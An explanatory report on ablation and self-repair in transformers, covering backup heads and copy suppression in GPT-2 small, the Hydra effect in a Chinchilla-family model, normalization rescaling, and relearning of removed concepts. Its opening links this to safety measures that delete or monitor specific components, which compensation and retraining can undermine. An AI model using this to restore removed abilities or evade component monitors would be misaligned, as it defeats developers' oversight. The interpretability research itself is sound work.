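# Where functions relocate inside transformers after components are ablated

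## Ablation and what it means for a function to move

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, produce each prediction by adding up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of internal parts. To learn what one part does, researchers often remove it, which they call ablation, and record what the model loses. The reasoning is the same as in a neuroscience lesion study. If the model can no longer do a task, the missing part probably mattered for it.

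Transformers complicate this logic because the remaining parts often make up for some of the loss. This is called compensation, and it can happen immediately, without any change to the weights, or gradually, as the damaged model is trained further. Compensation matters in practice because some safety measures act on a small, identified part of a model. A developer might delete the neurons that respond to a dangerous concept, or monitor the few attention heads that the model relies on to refuse harmful requests. These measures work only while the function stays where the developer found it.

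### The residual stream and what writes to it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own.

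Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a value vector at every position, takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and projects the sum into the stream at the receiving position. The weights depend on how well a query vector at the receiving position matches key vectors at the positions it can attend to. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can remove one without changing the others in that layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads in a layer are usually followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. Each neuron in the MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In this report, "component" means a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a whole layer.

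Every component adds its output to the same sum, so any component can affect any later one, adjacent or not, as Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Removing one component's output changes the input to every later component. An output stays in the sum until a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream, dividing it by a number σ that is proportional to the vector's length. It then compares the result with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The outcome is a logit, a raw score, for every token, and a standard function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Leaving constants aside, and writing c₁, c₂ and so on for the component outputs and w for the direction of a given token:

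logit = (c₁·w + c₂·w + c₃·w + …) / σ

When σ is fixed, the prediction splits into one contribution per component. But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing a component can shorten the stream vector and shrink σ. This enlarges every other contribution, even if no other component has changed its output.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence comes from one small grammar task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and "John" is a plausible wrong answer. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

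The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It cancels anything that makes both names more likely, such as a context that calls for a name. GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which Wang and colleagues built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. That difference corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its mean probability was only 49% because many other words could follow.

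### Kinds of ablation

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run, and the choice of replacement affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, was noisy, probably because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Mean ablation supplies that average, so it removes only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If a head always outputs some name, for example, its ablated output still indicates a name but not which one. The choice of reference inputs therefore determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

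Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text. Single replacements also give erratic results, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results. A more careful variant, counterfactual ablation, takes the replacement from a matched input that differs only in the information under study, such as the same sentence with other names.

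*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that all of these methods mix together. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement introduces false information or creates a combination of signals that did not occur in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that harms the model's performance least, then compared the remaining loss on the indirect object task with the loss under each older method.

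| Ablation | Replacement | What stays in place | Loss under the best constant, as a share of the loss under this method (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing, not even the usual average | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over reference inputs | Whatever those inputs have in common | 33.0% |
| Resample | Output on a random other input | A realistic signal about the wrong input | 17.7% |
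| Counterfactual | Output on a matched input | Everything the two inputs share | 88.9% |

Li and Janson conclude that spoofing dominates the figures from zero, mean and resample ablation. If so, spoofing inflates a component's measured importance while compensation reduces it, and a single number cannot show how much each contributes. Compensation is still a problem for their own measure, because the constant they tune to do the least harm may partly be one that later components respond well to. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further and treat these three methods as points on one scale of how much signal is removed, an amount the experimenter does not control.

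Removing any component also reduces the model's capacity somewhat, whatever that component did. Li and Subramani therefore compared each ablation with the ablation of a random set of components of the same number and type. As a harder test, they removed the components identified for one task and measured the damage to a different task. With one of their two methods for finding the components, removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. A large drop in accuracy can thus come from removing components that the model needs for almost every task.

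### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The total effect of ablating a head is the change in the prediction when every later component recomputes with the altered stream. The head's direct effect is its own term in the sum, which is the only term that can change the prediction if all other components, and σ, keep their values from the intact run. A researcher can compute the direct effect without ablation by taking the dot product of the head's output and the token's direction, then dividing by σ.

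One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a component also deprives later components of its output. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model: ablation did less damage than the missing term alone should have done. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a measure:

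self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the model's output after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda apply the formula to the logit of the correct next token, but it works the same way for a logit difference.

In an invented example, a model has a logit difference of 3.6 on some prompt, and one head contributes 2.0 of it directly. If nothing else responded, ablating the head would leave 1.6. Instead, the ablated model has a logit difference of 3.1. The output has fallen by only 0.5, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, meaning that other parts of the model have supplied 1.5 of the missing 2.0. This calculation assumes that whatever replaces the head's output contributes nothing directly to the logit difference. If the replacement contributed 0.1, the head's direct effect would have fallen by 1.9 and self-repair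 would be 1.4.

The result can also be negative. If the logit difference had dropped by 2.6, the formula would give −0.6. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components depended on the head's output and performed worse without it. A negative result is normal for a head early in the network, which has a direct effect close to zero and produces information that later components use. The formula is therefore mainly informative about components that write directly to the answer.

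It also doesn't show what produced the 1.5. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a two-part model whose output is x plus a response to x, where x is 2. In one version, the response always cancels x, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0, and after zero ablation of x it is 0 − 0 = 0. In the other, the response is zero until x is removed and then supplies 2, so the output is 2 both before and after. Ablation leaves the output unchanged in both versions, and the formula gives both a self-repair of 2. But the response replaces x only in the second version. In the first, it drops to zero because there is nothing left to cancel.

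### Three events called relocation

People say a function has moved when it survives the ablation of the components that seemed to carry it. This can mean that the model repaired itself, that the function migrated, or that the function was never in those components. Evidence for one of these explanations does not support the others.

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to prediction. It does not change the weights, so it lasts only as long as the ablation. In the best-known case, Wang and colleagues removed the primary components of the indirect object task, the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Backup heads that normally contribute little to the answer did the copying instead.

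Migration requires further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly each responded to location names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, so any self-repair had almost no effect. The score rose to 0.915 after two epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining, and to 0.928 after eight. Retraining had changed the weights, so the recovered ability no longer depended on an intervention. Removing half of a model's neurons is a very coarse cut, and the collapse alone does not show that the ability had been confined to them. The recovery does show that a test run immediately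 after removal can indicate complete success without predicting how the model will perform after a few epochs of retraining.

In the remaining case, researchers block a component while the model is first learning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a matching task. Each sequence showed two labelled images and then a third image, and the model had to give the label of the image from the same class. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise them. Instead it used induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current item and copy what came after it. The second layer had eight heads. Singh and colleagues switched off all but one throughout training, and repeated the run with each head as the one left on. The model reached near-perfect accuracy with any single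 head, only somewhat later than with all eight. Head 3, the strongest in the full model, also learned fastest alone, but the rest of the order did not carry over. Head 1, for example, was second strongest in the full model but among the slowest alone.

The function did not move in these runs, because the blocked heads never had it. The runs show how many places could have hosted it, which ablating a finished model cannot show. Such an ablation shows that the model needs a head at that point in its training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, but not whether forming the head gave the model its ability. Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested that stronger claim by changing the architecture. Induction normally takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first copy information about each token to the position after it. The team built this step into the attention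 computation, so the circuit could form within a single layer.

### What a good score after ablation leaves open

Singh and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time in their finished model, which had an accuracy of 99.99%. Removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy to around 98%, and removing any other head made almost no difference. Accuracy was also around 98% when they kept Head 3 and switched off the other seven. Head 3 can therefore do almost the whole task alone, although removing only that head makes it look nearly dispensable.

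The eight heads sit in the last layer of a model without MLP layers, so nothing downstream except the final normalization could have reacted to the loss. The other seven heads were already contributing, and their sum was enough to keep the right answer ranked first. A good score after ablation therefore does not require self-repair. Accuracy is especially insensitive to such losses because it records only which answer ranks first. In the invented example of the head that contributes 2.0, a fall from 3.6 to 1.6 with no repair would still leave the answer correct.

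Ablating several heads together catches some of this redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour from each of several models. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models drew from repeated text, so every model kept some of the ability. Someone who tested only the least affected model could have concluded that induction heads hardly matter.

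Rushing and Nanda partly defend the method. A researcher mapping a circuit, the set of components behind a behaviour, needs to know only which components belong to it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so the important ones still stand out and only borderline ones are misclassified. This defence is reasonable for mapping circuits, but it helps much less when a developer has removed a component and wants assurance that the function is gone, because the developer is concerned with whatever part of the function survives.

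The defence is weaker still for the components that compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from an intact value of 2.57. This small fall understates the name movers' contribution because backup heads compensate for their loss. Removing a backup head from an intact model also has little effect, because the name movers are still working. When Gong and colleagues removed both groups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They also proved that a backup that is completely idle in the intact model can give the same measurements there as a component that does nothing at all. The measurements differ only after the primary components are removed.

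## Backup heads in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small while working out how it does the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues traced how the model comes to prefer "Mary" over "John" and attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. They started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they call path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along routes that reach a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's query, without passing through any other attention head. If the logit difference drops, that route carried information needed for the task.

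The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Researchers label a head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting both from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Role in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
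| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repeated name by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little |

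### From the repeated name to the answer

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the first one's position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce the same result less directly. Previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that copy.

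An induction head would normally predict "went" next, but in this circuit, later heads use its output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentences had the names in other positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When the names differed but their positions stayed the same, it fell by less than 8% as much.

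The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") bring this information to the final word, "to", where the model has to produce its answer. On average, 0.51 of their attention from that position goes to the second "John". They write to the name movers' queries, and the name movers then attend less to "John". Their output carries both the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues altered the two signals separately and found that their effects roughly add up:

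logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and the identity signal counts as 0 when it refers to a random name. When both signals were inverted, the model preferred "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before the inversion.

The name movers then copy the right name, to which they give an average of 0.59 of their attention. Each raises the logit of whichever name it attends to. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

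The two negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. They pass the copying test in 98% of cases when the sign of their output is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. They therefore make the right answer less likely in the intact model. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when its prediction is wrong.

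### Removing the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model. Heads that had previously increased the logit difference slightly were now the main contributors to it. The negative name movers reduced it less than before, and head 10.7 now increased it.

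Wang and colleagues used the name "backup name movers" for eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect of more than 2% after the ablation, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, four of these heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble weak name movers. Two others, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the wrong name, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

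Not every head in this group compensates for the loss of the name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and an earlier layer than the third, so ablating the name movers cannot have changed what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Their measured effect could change only through the final normalization or the response of later MLP layers. Only the six backups in layers 10 and 11 could change their own output.

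When Gong and colleagues reran the ablation, the eight heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution rose in steps as they ablated more of the name movers, while that of a matched set of random heads stayed flat. To test whether the response mattered, they ablated the name movers but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference was then 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. This is direct evidence that the change in the backups' output protects the answer. But the drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, which suggests that something else in the model made up part of the loss when the backups could not respond.

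Individually, most backups matter little even after the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the 26-head circuit, removed the name movers, and then removed six of the backups one after another. Removing these six lowered the logit difference from 2.11 to 0.81. The largest drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but a head's behaviour in the intact model poorly predicts what it does after an ablation. Gong and colleagues use this difference in a search method called conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their importance grows after an ablation.

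Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without any backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But the simpler circuit failed a second test, in which they removed the same heads from it and from the full model, because the full model kept much more of its performance.

### Copy suppression

The negative heads' part in the repair has the clearest explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does one job, in three steps:

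1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head writes against the token's direction, which lowers its logit.

The phrase "All's fair in love and war" shows why this is useful. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, so the model predicts "war" instead. Without 10.7, the model completes the phrase with "love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing that accompanied the paper.

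The second step depends on the match between queries and keys. When the model is predicting a token, the residual stream has a large component along that token's direction. McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query made from one token's direction and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. For the third step, they calculated what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

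These calculations describe idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the account on real text. They restricted head 10.7 to the proposed mechanism: it could only suppress tokens it attended to, and it could attend only to the 5% of tokens in the context that were most strongly predicted. They compared the resulting shift in the model's predictions with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect entirely. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the effect. The explanation therefore accounts for most of what the head does across general text, not only in the indirect object task.

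Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its score. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the name movers control this attention. They replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with the equivalent from a sentence with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to the two original names, with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

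To measure how much of the repair this accounts for, they recorded each later attention head's direct contribution to the logit difference before ablating the name movers (x) and afterwards (y). A head's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the sum of the changes in all these heads:

share = (y − x) / Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the net change among later heads. This measure counts weaker opposition to the correct name as repair. A hypothetical head whose contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as much as one that rises from 0 to 1.0, although it still favours the wrong name. A large part of the repair therefore happens without a substitute head copying the correct name. The 39% is not a share of the loss that the ablation caused. Heads whose contribution fell reduce the net change, which makes the other heads' shares larger.

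The same mechanism lets one negative head compensate for the other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches head 11.10 intact, and 11.10 suppresses it more strongly. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this route accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error. So a researcher who ablates a head that works against the answer can also underestimate its role.

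### How the name movers hold the backups back

The other backup heads also respond to the name movers' output. When the name movers predict "Mary", these backups attend to "Mary" less, whereas the negative heads attend to it more. The backups copy what they attend to, so in the intact model they copy "Mary" only weakly. Without the name movers, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it more strongly.

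| Head type | Attention to the right name when the name movers predict it | Effect of attending to it | What changes when the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More | Lowers its logit | Less attention, so less suppression |
| Backup | Less | Raises its logit | More attention, so more copying |

McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the weights, without running the model on any sentence. For each of 141 names, they calculated what a name mover would write after attending to that name, and used the result as the query of a later head. They ranked the names by how well their keys matched this query. The later head attends to the copied name if that name ranks near 1, and avoids it if it ranks near 141. Negative heads tended to attend to the copied name, and backup heads tended to avoid it.

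In the intact model, the name movers' output turns head 11.2's attention away from the right name, which would help explain why the head mostly copies the wrong one. When the name movers are ablated, that influence disappears, and the same copying can support the right answer. The backups' queries change because one of their inputs is missing, so nothing in the model has to detect a failure.

Rescaling by the final normalization accounts for only a small part of the growth in the backups' contributions. When Gong and colleagues fixed every normalization factor at its value from the intact run, the eight backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance, while the growth in other heads mostly vanished.

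### What the name movers' signal contains

It is less clear which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. The component along the right name's direction is the part that raises that name's logit. McDougall and colleagues split the change in the name movers' output after ablation into this component and everything perpendicular to it, then fed each part separately into the queries of later heads. Leaving out the component along the name's direction made little difference to most of the backup heads, so the signal that suppresses them must be mainly in the perpendicular part.

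A second test, which added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the queries of later heads, gave the same result. The negative heads attended more and more to the right name, even when the added vector contained only the component along that name's direction. The backup heads did not show a matching decline in attention when they received only that component.

Even the negative heads do not fully fit the simple account. When McDougall and colleagues broke down head 10.7's preference for the right name, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the name's direction contributed slightly more than the part along it. They could not say what the perpendicular part represents, and *All's Fair in Love and Love* lists the head's query input as the project's main gap. A researcher trying to predict compensation from the model's developing answer alone would therefore miss much of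 the signal that controls it.

Copy suppression alone also doesn't explain why head 10.7 began to favour the correct name after the ablation, because less suppression would bring the head's contribution closer to zero but would not change its sign.

The list of compensating heads is probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched greedily for sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the intact logit difference. They could not interpret most of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes. They suggested that backups exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test the idea.

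### One small model and fifteen templates

All of these results come from sentences with a narrow structure. Every name is a single token from a list of 100, the places and objects come from short lists of common words, and one person always gives or says something to the other. Small departures from these templates make the model behave differently from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. An extra mention of "John" caused no such drop, so the added length was not the cause. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too, which never happens in the original sentences.

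The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues could remove any one of them except the first without much damage. When they removed all the layers after the first together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. This could reflect redundancy or compensation among the layers, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

Evidence from other models is suggestive but limited. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them do not attend to either name. McDougall and colleagues found that the two clearest copy suppressors in that model are among its three most negative heads on the task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models trained without dropout. In a version of GPT-2 small trained at Stanford,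 one head opposed the right name less after they ablated the name movers, as head 10.7 does. But that head attended equally to both names in the intact model, so the kind of copy suppression seen in 10.7 does not explain the change.

Head roles can also change within GPT-2 small. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the model on the indirect object task. Afterward, backup head 10.10 acted as a name mover even with nothing ablated, and the negative heads were stronger.

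## How later layers compensate in larger models

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts that stop just before the answer, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they took the token that the intact model scored highest, ablated a whole attention or MLP layer at the final position, and measured how that token's logit changed.

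### The Hydra effect

To find out which layers responded, McGrath and colleagues calculated every layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. Layers below the ablated one cannot change, and the ablated layer's own effect falls to about zero, so any other difference is a response by a later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although later layers usually replace only part of the lost effect.

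Many later MLP layers also compensated, but by a different mechanism. In the intact model they lowered the answer's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation they lowered it less, which helped offset the support the answer had lost.

Adding up the changes in all later layers gives the compensatory effect of an ablation:

compensatory effect = Σ ΔDE (later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE (later MLP layers)

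ΔDE is a later layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. Suppose an attention layer contributes 2.0 to the answer's logit. After its ablation, a later attention layer rises from 0.3 to 1.1, and a late MLP layer rises from −0.9 to −0.3. Their ΔDEs are 0.8 and 0.6, so the total compensatory effect is 1.4, and the answer's logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for compensation, though Wang and colleagues had suggested that it caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

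The experiment does not show whether the replacement layer restores only the lost support for the answer or also restores other information that the ablated layer would have passed on. McGrath and colleagues point out that either would fit their finding that most later attention layers behaved as before. They did not look inside the layers, so they could not identify the heads responsible or the signal that those heads responded to.

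### Compensation at different depths

McGrath and colleagues repeated these measurements for every layer and every prompt. For each ablated attention layer, they fitted a line across the prompts relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect. The closeness of the fit measures how predictable the response is, and the slope measures how much of the lost contribution later layers restore.

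The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers changed. When layer 23 had contributed a lot to the answer on a prompt, the later layers reliably made a large adjustment. The share of the loss that they restored depends on the line's slope rather than on how well it fits, and the slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

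Early and very late ablations did not show this pattern. Removing an early attention layer did a lot of damage, but the layer had contributed almost nothing directly to the answer, so later layers had almost no direct contribution to replace. A very late layer does contribute directly, but few layers come after it to compensate.

Attention layers also contributed much more to the compensation for early ablations than for late ones. By layer 22, the change in the MLP layers was the better predictor of the compensation, and at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation was reduced erasure. The most predictable compensation in the study therefore involved very little takeover by other attention layers.

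### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated smaller components and used broader text. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training dataset. They also tested other Pythia sizes, GPT-2 small and medium, and Meta's Llama-7B. Because a typical head contributes much to the prediction on only a few tokens, they based most of their measurements on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

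Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit of the correct next token, but by less than the head had contributed. Compensation therefore also occurs outside factual prompts and the indirect object task, and removing a single head is enough to cause it.

Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicted the damage from ablating the head. They suggest that the model may repair the loss of this head almost completely.

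On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the logit of the correct token was higher without the head than with it.

Rushing and Nanda expected ablating single heads to give cleaner results than ablating whole layers, but it did not. The two studies differ in model, type of text and token tracked, so it is unclear why the response was so regular at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model and so erratic in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. Either way, a head with 50% repair on average might have almost none on the prompts that matter to a particular user.

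### Rescaling by the final normalization

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In this model, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same input, so the final normalization is the only later step that can compensate for ablating a head in the last layer.

Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector and so lowers the divisor σ, which scales up everything else. Writing σ′ for the value after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a token's logit when no other component responds:

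Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDE

The first term is the gain from scaling up the token's original logit. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, which the smaller σ also scales up. The first term can offset much of the second because a token's whole logit is usually far larger than one head's share of it.

In a hypothetical example, ablating a head reduces the length of the residual stream vector from 102 to 100, so σ/σ′ is 1.02. Before ablation, the correct token has a logit of 12, including 1 from the head, and a rival token has a logit of 2, with no contribution from the head.

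| | Intact model | Head removed, σ held fixed | Head removed, σ recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 12.00 | 11.00 | 11.22 |
| Rival token | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Difference | 10.00 | 9.00 | 9.18 |

A 2% change in length restored 0.22 of the correct token's lost logit, or 22% of the head's direct effect. It restored 0.18 on the logit difference.

Rescaling can also overshoot, leaving a token's logit higher than it was before the ablation. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to the correct token's logit of 12, and ablating the head shortens the residual vector by about 2%. Normalization then multiplies the remaining 11.9 by about 1.02, which gives a logit of about 12.14. The gain depends on the size of the whole logit and the change in the vector's length, so it need not be proportional to the head's contribution to that token.

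The vector tends to shrink because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it takes away length. If the output pointed in exactly the same direction, replacing it with zeros would leave the normalized vector unchanged. Rushing and Nanda note that their choice of tokens strengthens this effect, because when one head strongly predicts the correct token, other components probably do too.

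How often the normalization factor σ falls also depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the tokens where the head contributed most, σ fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Resample ablation substitutes an output from another text, which has some length of its own but is unlikely to align with the rest of the stream. With another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalization factor fixed.

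Across many layers, rescaling restored an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculated this figure by subtracting the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. They treat it as a rough indication because the share on a single token can be extreme. To limit the influence of such values on the average, they counted any share below zero as zero and any share above 100% as 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that rescaling restores about a third of the loss on a typical token, or that it restores all of the loss or more on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others.

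The figure is a share of the head's direct effect. It is easy to misread as a share of the repair, and the paper describes it that way in one passage. If the model repaired half of a head's direct effect, and rescaling restored 30% of that direct effect, rescaling would account for 60% of the repair.

Rescaling seems to matter much less in some other settings. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling when they swap a component's value instead of deleting it. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization in GPT-2 small, most of the backup response remained.

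### Neurons that stop opposing a head

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the remaining repair to individual neurons in the MLP layers that perform what they call anti-erasure. They describe a head that adds x to a token's logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net increase of 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the later component's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Because the head's direct effect was x, the formula for self-repair gives 0.7x.

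When a head adds x to a logit and a later component opposes it, ablating the head can lower the logit by less than x because the opposition also weakens. This compensation requires the head's output to cause the opposition. If something earlier in the model drove both components, ablating the head would leave the opposition in place, and the logit would fall by the full x.

One experiment ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which feeds into the last MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most, the experiment identified the neuron whose direct effect rose most after the ablation. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less once the head was removed. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only its total output would have missed the neuron's opposing effect.

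A few neurons can do a large part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8, in the second-to-last layer of Llama-7B. On more than 40% of the tokens where this head mattered most, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They found similar concentration in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

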